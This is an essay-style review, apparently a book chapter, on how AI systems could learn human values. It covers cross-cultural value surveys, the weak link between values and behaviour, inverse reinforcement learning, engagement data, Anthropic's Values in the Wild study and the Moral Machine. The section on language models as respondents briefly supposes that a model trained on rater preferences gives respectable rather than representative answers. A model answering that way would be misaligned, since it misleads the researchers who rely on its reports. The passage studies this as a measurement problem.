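Suppose a translator renders "humble" with a word that sounds servile. People in that country care about modesty as much as people elsewhere, but they all rate the portrait one point lower. Since it is one of two items for tradition, the country's raw score for tradition falls by 0.5. Centring corrects little of this, because each person's mean over the 21 items falls by only 1/21, or about 0.05, so the centred score is still about 0.45 too low. A newspaper could then report that the country has rejected tradition, when the score fell only because of the translation.

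GESIS ran the test on all 29 countries. It measured how well the statistical model fits the answers with an index on which 1 is a perfect fit. Under a common rule, a drop of more than 0.010 from one stage to the next is too large. The index was 0.892 when the model only required the same items to belong together, 0.887 when it also required equal loadings, and 0.804 when it also required equal intercepts. The last drop, 0.083, is well over the limit, so the questionnaire has metric but not scalar invariance. GESIS concludes that researchers can compare averages within a country but not across all these countries. Earlier studies of the same questionnaire had also found violations of invariance. Researchers can still compare averages across smaller sets of countries whose intercepts match.

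Better questionnaires are part of the remedy. GESIS recommends Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire for comparing countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) tested it on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, in 32 language versions. Almost all the values met the requirements up to equal loadings.

The European Social Survey has also replaced its questionnaire, starting with the 2025–26 round. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, which has 20 items, nearly all one sentence long. The old portraits often made two statements, so a respondent who agreed with only one had no good answer. The new items refer to "this person" so that men and women can use the same form. This is harder in French than in English, which has "they", because *la personne* takes the feminine pronoun "elle".

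Interviews in Arabic, German and Russian with 21 people in Germany revealed problems that statistics could not have explained. Refugees from Ukraine asked whether they should answer as they were before the war or as they were now. It was also unclear which state an item about wanting a strong state referred to. The team added the word "now" to the instructions and told translators that "the state" means the one where the respondent lives. Sommer and colleagues expect the relative importance of values within and across countries to stay largely stable under the new questionnaire, but left both this and measurement invariance to be tested when the data came in. Scores from the old and new questionnaires are not directly comparable, which interrupts a record of values that goes back to 2002.

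### Differences within and between countries

People often talk about "Chinese values" or "American values" as if most of the variation lay between countries. Statisticians can check this by splitting the total variation (the variance) in a rating into a part that comes from differences between country averages and a part that comes from differences among people in the same country. The share that lies between countries is

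between-country variance ÷ (between-country variance + within-country variance)

The share would be 100% if everyone within each country gave the same answer and countries differed, and zero if all countries had the same average.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three large data sets to examine how far countries differ and how far people within them agree. In the first, 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries answered Schwartz's older questionnaire. In the second, representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries answered the portraits. The third came from the World Values Survey, a separate international project, and had representative samples of 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement on value priorities across countries, which they take to refute strong claims that culture determines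 values. Values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence were important nearly everywhere. Only conformity showed a pattern that would make it a good measure of culture, in the sense of meanings shared by the members of a society.

Countries may look more alike than they are because people compare themselves with their neighbours. A Swede who says that tradition is important to him may mean that it is important by Swedish standards. Fischer and Schwartz considered this explanation, along with national differences in how people use the scale, and ruled out both.

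In GESIS's figures for the 21 portraits, Germany differs most from the average of all 29 countries on the one about having a good time and spoiling oneself. Germans gave it 4.61 on average, against 4.06 overall, a gap of 0.55. The standard deviation among Germans, roughly the typical distance of one German from the German average, was 1.11, about twice the gap. On wanting to be rich, the gap was 0.40 and the standard deviation was 1.28. These comparisons are rough because Germany is itself part of the overall average, other pairs of countries may differ more, and some of each gap may come from intercepts that do not match.

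Even a real difference between countries can be a poor guide to what an individual values. Suppose that 10% of the variance in some value lies between countries. Two compatriots will then typically differ by only about 5% less than two people from different countries (because √0.9 ≈ 0.95). An AI system given only a user's nationality could infer very little about what she values. This favors Russell's plan for a separate model of each person over one model per nation.

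### How well survey values predict behaviour

Schwartz's theory holds that values guide action, so people who score high on a value should behave accordingly. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) reports that studies of basic values generally find weak to moderate effects on behaviour. In the studies it reviews of general moral values, such as care and fairness, the significant correlations with particular kinds of behaviour stayed within about 0.2 to 0.3. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that a value accounts for, which here is at most 4% to 9%.

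If you picked two people at random and bet that the one with the higher score for the value also does more of the behaviour, you would win about 60% of the time with a correlation of 0.3 and about 56% with 0.2, compared with 50% by guessing. These figures assume that both measures follow a bell curve.

In GESIS's analysis of the European Social Survey, the correlation between benevolence and how often people worked for voluntary or charitable organisations was 0.06. For universalism it was 0.04, and for power −0.07. With more than 50,000 respondents these correlations are statistically significant, but each accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Correcting for noise in the two-item benevolence score, which weakens the correlation, only raises it from 0.06 to about 0.07 (dividing by the square root of the score's alpha, 0.65). A better explanation may be that benevolence, as Schwartz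 defines it, concerns the people around you. A woman who drives her mother to the hospital every week has acted on that value, but she could still answer "never" to the question about charities.

The strength of the link between values and behaviour also depends on the value. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found that stimulation and tradition relate strongly to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction relate moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. The weak result for benevolence is unfortunate, since it is one of the values people would most like a helpful machine to learn. Norms may partly explain it. If nearly everybody helps a friend move house because friends expect it, then helping reveals little about who cares most.

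In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022) offer a partial defence. They estimated the correlation between a value and behaviour separately at different levels of the value's importance, and found it stronger among people who rate the value highly than among those who rate it low. A single overall correlation hides this difference. The finding would mean that a survey is most informative about the values a person holds most strongly, which are perhaps the most important ones for a machine to learn correctly.

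However, Lee and colleagues relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, as do most studies in this area. A man who thinks of himself as generous will tend to say that he values generosity and behaves generously, whether or not he does. Van den Berg and colleagues suspect that the published effects are too large for this reason, and because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. In three studies, they related general moral values to everyday behaviour, including volunteering and compliance with COVID-19 measures, and again found that the values predicted behaviour only weakly. Values worded for the particular situation predicted it somewhat better.

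They explain the weakness by breaking a decision into stages. A person has to notice that a value is at stake, judge which action is right, form the intention to do it, and then do it. Circumstances can interfere at every stage. They imagine a civil servant who puts fairness above loyalty and would refuse to issue a friend a permit without due procedure. If that friend and a stranger were drowning and he could save only one, he would save his friend rather than toss a coin, even though his questionnaire answers would be the same in both situations.

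The surveys may be right about what people value even though they predict behavior only weakly. Russell's listener at the fridge, for example, valued his health while he was eating. But designers who want to predict behavior need other evidence, and a rise in people's value scores would be poor evidence that they behave any better.

### Who answers, and how they want to look

Much psychological research studies educated people in rich Western countries, often students. Fischer and Schwartz's data from the largest number of countries came from students and teachers, who are easy to recruit but unlike many of their compatriots. Schwartz notes that his questionnaires usually distinguish the values better in large samples and in more developed nations, so the theory may look better supported there than elsewhere.

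The main remedy is to choose respondents at random from the whole population. The European Social Survey does this among people in private households and aims for a response rate of at least 70%. GESIS also weights the answers to correct for some people's higher chance of selection. Weighting cannot make up for groups that nobody interviewed, such as farmers in a sample of Cairo students, so researchers have to interview them, preferably outside Europe as well. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 57-item questionnaire, given to 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60, consistently measures the 19 values.

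Even good samples can differ in ways that can be mistaken for cultural differences. In the 2012 data, 63.8% of the Russian respondents had education beyond secondary school, against 10.6% of the Portuguese. Across the 29 countries, people with more years of schooling gave less weight to tradition (a correlation of −0.19). A comparison of Russian and Portuguese values would therefore partly reflect education, and researchers should check whether the difference remains among people with similar education.

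People also want to make a good impression. Across all countries, the portrait of someone loyal to friends averaged 5.09, and the portrait of someone who wants to be rich averaged 3.10. Perhaps people care more about friends than money, but they would also give these answers if they wanted an interviewer to like them. Centring does not solve this problem, because it removes a tendency to rate everything highly, whereas the wish to impress raises ratings of respectable values and lowers the others.

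One remedy is to remove the interviewer. The European Social Survey is replacing face-to-face interviews with questionnaires that people complete alone, online or on paper, which may make it easier for them to admit to a love of money. Another remedy is to make people choose between values, as the older questionnaire does in part, so that they cannot claim all the admirable ones equally. Someone who has to choose between loyalty and fairness reveals a priority even if both make her look good. This works less well for a choice between loyalty and wealth, where the flattering answer is obvious. For such choices, researchers need evidence of what people do when they have to give something up.

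### Language models as respondents

A language model can fill in a value questionnaire in seconds, and can do so repeatedly. A researcher might have it answer for itself and then find the country whose answers in the World Values Survey are closest. She might also tell it to answer as a retired teacher in Portugal and count the result as a simulated respondent, which would save the cost of finding a real one. Both uses have the same difficulties as comparing people, along with some new ones.

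Suppose a model's average rating for tradition is closer to the Dutch average than to the Polish one. If the intercepts differ between the two countries, part of that distance comes from the questionnaire. It would be safer to centre the scores and compare priorities, using only countries whose averages are comparable. The model should also answer the same items in several wordings and languages, because an answer that changes with the phrasing is not a stable priority. Developers train models to give answers that raters prefer, so a model may give respectable answers for much the same reason that a polite respondent does. People's questionnaire answers predict their conduct poorly, so we can't assume that a model's answers predict what it will do when it handles a nurse's messages.

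A simulated population has to match more than the average. Across the 29 countries, the portrait of someone who helps the people around them averaged 4.84, with a standard deviation of 0.99. If a thousand simulated respondents all answered 5, their average would be within 0.2 of the real one, but they would show none of the disagreement. People within a country differ so much that this would lose most of what the survey was for. The simulation should also reproduce the relations between answers, such as the way religiosity rises and falls around Schwartz's circle, including within groups that have left little writing for a model to learn from.

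Even when a model closely matches human answers, it may only have memorized them, because its training text can include the questionnaires and their published results. A fair test needs answers that were not public when the developer trained the model. A researcher could use the European Social Survey's new questionnaire for this, by recording a model's predictions for the 20 new items in each country and comparing them with the human answers. She would have to repeat the test with each new model, since a change in training can change the answers.

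Simulated respondents could still be useful for testing a questionnaire before paying anyone to answer it. They might reveal that a portrait makes two statements at once, or that a displaced person may not know which state an item refers to. But the German team learned of the second problem by interviewing refugees, and only more interviews would show what a simulation had missed. Simulation is least suitable as a replacement for people in Irving and Askell's plan, because the developer would be training the next model on the previous model's guesses.

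## Inferring values from what people do and write

Survey answers predict behaviour only weakly, so a researcher may prefer to infer values from behaviour. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer sets the machine's goals with a reward function, which gives a number to each thing that can happen, and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the researcher starts with the behaviour and works out which reward function would best explain it. Russell and Andrew Ng wrote one of the first papers on it in 2000.

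### From choices to values

Suppose a woman chooses between cake and fruit after lunch every day, and takes cake 70% of the time. If people always chose what they valued more, she would never vary, so the researcher has to allow for mistakes. The usual model makes the probability of each option proportional to an exponential:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

Here β (beta) is how reliably she picks what she values. At zero she chooses at random, and at very high values of β she almost always takes the better option. Dividing one probability by the other gives

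P(cake) ÷ P(fruit) = exp(β × (value of cake − value of fruit))

and therefore

value of cake − value of fruit = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ÷ β ≈ 0.85 ÷ β

If β is 1, she values cake 0.85 more than fruit. If β is 5, the gap is only 0.17, because a reliable chooser who still takes fruit three days in ten must be close to indifferent. If she has a craving and tends to choose against her values, β might be −1, which makes the gap −0.85 and means she values fruit more. All three accounts predict cake on 70% of days, so watching her for another year would not show which is right.

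The difference between 1 and 5 often doesn't matter, because it changes the size of the gap but not the order. It does matter when a machine has to weigh her dessert against someone else's. The sign matters even when she is the only person being served, because it determines which dessert the machine should bring.

Most behaviour consists of many linked actions, and the value of an early one depends on what it makes possible later. The researcher first describes what each action leads to, then lists candidate reward functions and gives each a starting probability. For every candidate she calculates how a person with those goals would probably act, using the model of choice, and compares this with what the person did. Bayes' rule then updates the probabilities:

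P(goals | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goals) × P(goals)

Suppose it is equally probable at the start that the woman values cake more than fruit by 0.85 or fruit more than cake by 0.85. She then takes cake at seven lunches out of ten. With β at 1, the odds become about 30 to 1, or (7/3)⁴, that she values cake more, while with β at −1, the same choices make it about 30 to 1 that she values fruit more.

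### Why behaviour alone does not settle what someone values

The cake example is a case of a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains her skill, bias and weakness. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

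Even if an observer already knew what a person would do in every situation, at least three absurd explanations would fit her behavior perfectly. She may want nothing and act from fixed habit. She may be perfectly rational and want, at each moment, exactly what she does. Or she may be perfectly incompetent and want to avoid everything she does. A machine that accepted the second explanation would find nothing in her life to improve, while one that accepted the third would try to stop her from doing anything she normally does.

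When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. But the absurd explanations are just such descriptions with a few lines added, so they are among the shortest available. Simplicity also fails to rule out the opposite of a person's real goals. If her real goals and planner explain her behaviour, so do the opposite goals combined with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever it is given, which adds only two minus signs to the program.

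A sensible explanation would probably be much longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include that difference. This part of the argument is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with psychology and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human irrationality. They prove the results about the absurd and reversed explanations, assuming a reasonable programming language.

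The observer needs normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree, so they must share some that they didn't learn from observation. A machine that learns from written records needs them too. If the woman writes in her diary that she wishes she had taken the fruit, the machine can use this only by assuming that she means it and that her regret is better evidence of her values than what she chose for lunch. Both assumptions are reasonable, but somebody has to make them, which weakens the case for leaving the whole job of inferring values to a capable machine with a large library.

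### What psychology supplies

Researchers can build into the planner the errors in choice that psychologists have documented. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and for present bias, the tendency to give immediate rewards too much weight. In its model, a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days, which counts for $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts for $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

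Only some people foresee that they will give in to temptation. Evans and colleagues imagine two women walking through a small town to lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop she passes. Beth has similar tastes but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. From Alice's walk, their program infers that she either chooses almost at random or failed to foresee the temptation. If she failed to foresee it, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them. If Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have been heading there without knowing it was shut.

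In a harder case, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A program that assumes only random error infers that she prefers doughnuts. The program that allows for present bias gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because on her way there she took a detour that makes most sense for someone avoiding temptation.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people had already seen the walker go to the café twice and knew that she had accurate information. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, people received no background, and 31 wrote explanations for a walk like Alice's and 40 for one like Beth's. The program and the people agreed on the three most likely explanations for each walk, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences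 above temptation. In the third, which used the case of the three meals, 54% of 50 people thought the walker preferred the café, close to the program's 59%. With a margin of error of 7 percentage points, this result is compatible with an even split, but far more people would have chosen the doughnut shop if they had simply counted visits.

These experiments compare the program's guesses with people's guesses about an imaginary person, who has no real preferences to check either against. Evans and colleagues themselves wanted a better standard. Their model also assumes that Alice's real preference is the one she has when she is far from the doughnut shop, and that the temptation she feels nearby is a distortion. This is a normative assumption. Most dieters would accept it, but a friend of Alice's might say that she loves doughnuts and that her plans are the mistake.

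Psychology can still help researchers decide what else to observe. The researcher in the dessert example could ask the woman to order a day ahead. If she orders fruit and then swaps it for cake when the trolley arrives, present bias explains both choices, while a steady preference for cake explains only the second.

When we infer people's values from their choices, a wrong model of their errors can mislead us more than the errors themselves. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this on simulated people. One example is a short-sighted agent who sees at most four steps ahead and walks to a poor reward nearby because a better one is out of sight. An observer who assumes ordinary noisy choice concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the other. Across the simulations, mistakes like this by the observer harmed inference far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did.

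Researchers disagree about how accurate the model of the person has to be. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that none of the standard models, including noisy choice, describes people correctly. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that a very mild error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred goals. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves a similar result for the worst case, but in its experiments, including an analysis of real human behaviour, the inferred goals became steadily more accurate as the model of the person improved. The two findings are compatible, since the worst case may be rare. If the experiments are more typical, each improvement in our understanding of how people make mistakes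 makes machines somewhat better at learning values, which is good evidence for the research claim.

### Learning from bad behaviour without copying it

Russell's reply about the listener at the fridge was that a machine can understand bad behaviour without copying it, which relies on such models. The machine would work out what the man wants from his life, including health, and then pursue those goals by better means than he does.

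The reply is right about what is possible, but inference is not automatically safer than copying. A machine that copied the woman in the dessert example would bring her cake on seven days out of ten. One that assumed β was 1 and maximised her reward would bring it every day, and one that assumed β was −1 would never bring it. Copying repeats her mistakes only as often as she makes them, while maximising turns a slight tendency into a rule, which may be wrong. A machine that stays uncertain, as Russell recommends, and treats both explanations as possible has a reason to ask her.

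Inferring values from behavior is also difficult when people have not yet learned how to get what they want. A beginner who burns the rice every evening does not want burnt rice, and her mistakes today are a poor guide to her mistakes next month. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, models the person as someone whose choices improve with experience. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring such a person's preferences and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

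Malice is a harder case than weakness. If a man humiliates his colleagues because he enjoys it, a machine cannot learn from his behaviour alone that it should not help him. It would have to learn that from the colleagues, whose preferences Russell also wants machines to take into account, or from a written rule.

### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media companies infer what people want from their behaviour on a very large scale, usually without modelling temptation. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether users wanted the tweets the algorithm chose for them.

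During two weeks in February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown them, while the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table compares the engagement feed with the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological feed.

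| What users reported | Difference in the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that the engagement feed kept people on the platform longer, so their behaviour implied that they preferred it. But users said they only slightly preferred it overall, and that they preferred the chronological feed for political tweets.

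Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the user rated highest. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed. But the hostility fell mainly because tweets attacking the user's own side disappeared, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The comparison was exploratory. About half of the small pool came from the engagement algorithm, so users may have had few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

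A later study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), found a wider gap. It compared feeds that young adults had curated with one that maximised engagement, and the curated feeds differed from the engagement feed more than randomly ordered feeds did. If engagement were only a noisy sign of what people say they want, the curated feeds should have been closer to the engagement feed than random ones were, so this looks more like a negative β than a low one. The curated feeds still contained a similar amount of material from across the political divide, which suggests that the one-sidedness in Milli and colleagues' third feed is avoidable.

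When people's survey answers conflict with their clicks, the data don't show which reflect their real values. Someone who asks for reliable news but reads gossip may be giving in to temptation, or she may like gossip and want to sound serious. Hiding which answer is the respectable one can make the second explanation less likely. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants complete Schwartz's questionnaire, and their scores determine the weights for re-ranking posts from their own Twitter feed. They then see the re-ranked feed beside Twitter's version, without labels.

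Choices made in advance would be even better evidence. Twitter let users switch to the chronological feed, and someone who switches in the morning because she knows how she will behave in the evening is like Beth taking the long way round. Because she has given something up to avoid temptation, her choice is harder to explain as a pose.

### Reading values from conversations

People now tell chatbots about their work, families and plans, so conversations contain both requests and the reasons for them. *Values in the Wild*, by Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), is the largest early attempt to infer values from these conversations. The team sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which a good answer depended more on judgment than on facts. For example, they would drop a question about the capital of France but keep one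 about changing careers.

A Claude model then read each conversation and listed the values in it as labels of one to four words. For the assistant, it counted both stated values and those implied by the assistant's choices, following the idea of revealed preference. For users, it counted only values they stated explicitly, to protect their privacy. If a user planning a family reunion writes that she wants it to strengthen family bonds, the label is "family bonds". The model does not infer a concern for poorer relatives from her mention that one resort costs more than a campsite.

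This produced 3,307 different values for the assistant and 2,483 for users. The most common user value was "authenticity", which appeared in 3.8% of the conversations, followed by "efficiency" (2.6%) and "clarity" (2.2%). The assistant's values were much more concentrated, and "helpfulness" and "professionalism" each appeared in more than a fifth of conversations.

To check the labels, six reviewers examined 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They thought of the values they would have named themselves, then judged whether the model's list covered these and whether it read too much or too little into the text. They accepted the labels in 98.8% of cases for the assistant and 93.8% for users, but reviewers may accept plausible labels that they would not have produced alone. Huang and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test whether the reviewers agreed with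 each other. They also warn that the labelling model may be biased towards finding helpfulness, because it came from the same family as the assistant.

The study's figures depend a lot on the instructions given to the model. When the model listed explicit user values, it found at least one in about 45% of conversations. Another prompt asked how the assistant had responded to the user's values, and allowed values that the user had "strongly implied". With that prompt, the model found values in 64.3% of the same sample.

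Anthropic (2026) ran into the same problem when it let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the totals. A badly worded question could sort conversations into misleading categories, and nobody could read the originals to catch the error. The groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

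Even a correct label may describe something other than the user's values. "Authenticity", for example, came up most in three tasks, which were writing marketing content, writing fiction, and preparing material for career advancement. A user who wants an advertisement to sound authentic doesn't necessarily value authenticity personally. In a WildChat conversation cited by Huang and colleagues, the user demands proof that currency trading is forbidden in Islam, but he may be a believer or a student writing an essay. In a request from *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a user asks what dignity means when it conflicts with personal freedom, which mentions two values without showing that the user holds either.

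The user may also have picked up the value from the assistant. In about 20% of the exchanges where Claude supported a user's values, Claude and the user both expressed the same value, and the method does not record who expressed it first. Huang and colleagues generally assume the user did, because the user speaks first, but this assumption is less safe in a long conversation than in a short one.

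Conversations in which people plainly weigh their own values seem to be rare. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) used a model to classify 10,000 opening requests from WildChat and score each for Schwartz's 19 values. Only 92 (0.9%) asked for advice. The count deliberately excludes conflicts that emerge later in a conversation or during other tasks, but even several times as many cases would give a machine little evidence about a typical user's values.

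The most direct way to check inferred values is to ask the person. *AI and My Values* (2026) used Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire to study how people perceived the values that a language model extracted from their chats with an AI companion over a month. A participant can object, for example, that she was only writing an advertisement and the text doesn't reflect her values. Her approval is weaker evidence than her objection, because most people readily accept that they are authentic and kind.

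Work since *Values in the Wild* has mostly studied models rather than users. Anthropic reused the study's 3,307 values to write scenarios that force a trade-off between two of them, and measured how far twelve models from several companies disagreed. Anthropic's 2026 successor study, as The Decoder reports, covered 309,815 conversations from two weeks in May, divided evenly among three Claude models and 20 languages. Anthropic grouped the value terms into 339 broader ones, then used those that tended to occur together to form four axes, such as warmth against rigour, for comparing models and languages. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), which uses the original list to label models' moral arguments, cautions that the list comes from assistant-style chats with one family of models.

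This is a sensible use of the method, because a company can change a model that expresses the wrong values, whether or not the model holds them in any deeper sense. The method is more limited as a way to learn what people value, because Huang and colleagues protect privacy by reporting only totals and dropping anything that appears in just a few conversations. Russell's plan requires a separate model of each person, built up over years, and a company could get that from chats only by keeping the records this method discards.

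## Asking people for judgments and checking the quality of the answers

If a company cannot tell from a chat whether a user values authenticity or is only writing an advertisement, it could ask her. Asking also works for situations that hardly anyone has faced, such as choosing which pedestrian a car should hit, where there is no behaviour to learn from. But if people's answers depend on how a researcher words the question, a machine trained on those answers will learn the effects of the wording along with people's values.

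### The Moral Machine

The best-known large-scale survey of moral judgments is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. It shows a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions, made by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

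Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes babies, doctors, homeless people and pets. The software varies nine features of the accident: species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the victims are pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car has to swerve. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas and only 13 in a session. The software combines the features at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of one while averaging over the others:

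effect of age = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)

The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the old. In a dilemma between the young and the old, one of the two groups survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Visitors must therefore have spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%.

The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured people who crossed legally and, less strongly, women, the fit and people of high status. They had only a slight preference for pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course. The preference for the young conflicts with the rules for self-driving cars that a German government commission issued in 2017, which forbid any distinction by age. Among the about 493,000 visitors who filled in a survey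 about themselves, all nine preferences, including this one, kept the same direction regardless of age, gender, income, education, politics or religion.

The strength of these preferences varied by country. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their results were, which gave three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. Respondents in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a weaker preference for saving the young. Those in the Southern cluster, which consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence, had a stronger preference for saving women and fit people, and a weaker one for saving humans over pets. Visitors from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and visitors from more unequal countries cared more about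 status. To check that translation had not produced the clusters, the researchers repeated the analysis with people who had looked only at the pictures, and found the same three.

The visitors chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues admit this, but point out that countries culturally closer to the United States, according to the World Values Survey, also tend to give answers closer to the American ones (a correlation of 0.49). This is some evidence that the differences between countries are real, but it doesn't show that the averages are right. If people who enjoy online puzzles about car crashes cared more about saving children than other people in their country did, and this were true everywhere, the average preference for saving children could be too high in every country while the differences between countries stayed the same.

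### What people say when they have a third option

A visitor who thinks a car should ignore gender has no way to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this matters. They recruited roughly representative samples of the United States and British populations, 2,352 people in total, and randomly gave each person one of two versions of the question. In the first, people had to choose which of two groups the car should save. In the second, they could also answer that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally.

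When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. The two results are compatible, since someone can want a car to ignore gender and still save the woman if forced to decide. But an engineer who had seen only the forced choices might build a car that sacrifices men, and nearly everybody would object to it. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the website had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well have revealed a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people want racist cars. Human raters who train a language model can face a similar problem when they have to pick the better of two answers but think the difference between them should not count.

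Awad and colleagues replied to Bigman and Gray that the new question was also biased, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third, equal treatment, did not. An equally accurate description of equal treatment would be killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, where the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study, though 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender.

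Choosing equality also leaves open what the car should do, because it still has to hit somebody. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) replaced the vague third option with definite rules that take no account of who the victims are: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Averaged over dilemmas about age, gender and status, 76% of answers favoured the impartial option when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. Impartiality remained popular for gender (90%) but not for age.

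| Third option offered in the question about age | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally | 77% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 61% |
| Follow a stated rule, such as choosing at random | 41% |

The figures come from different groups of people, and the last group had only 102, so the wording may not explain the whole decline. Still, the majority view changed from ignoring age to saving the young.

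The Moral Machine had also collected answers in a less loaded format. After their 13 decisions, visitors could set a slider for each feature, with equal treatment in the middle. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people who cross legally remained strong. For gender, fitness and social status, the most common setting was equal treatment, although the same people's decisions had favoured the rich. The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's decisions, which probably pulled the settings towards those decisions. The shift on status happened despite this, so it is good evidence that people rejected a bias their own decisions had revealed.

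Only some preferences therefore persist when the question format changes. A developer can trust the preference for saving more lives much more than the preference for saving high-status people. The developer could not have learned this from the first 39 million answers, because collecting more answers to the same question only makes the estimate more precise.

### Other reasons why answers vary

Small changes in wording can affect people's moral judgments. OpenAI's announcement of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions a finding that people judge an action more or less wrong depending on whether the question contains the word "morally".

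Training and responsibility do not remove such effects. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and the courts, lists experiments with made-up cases in which jurors and professional judges were susceptible to framing, anchoring (where a number mentioned earlier influences a later estimate) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). In real decisions, judges have also been somewhat more likely to rule against one side just after ruling for it, as though a run of similar verdicts had to end. A rater working through a long list of moral cases could easily do the same.

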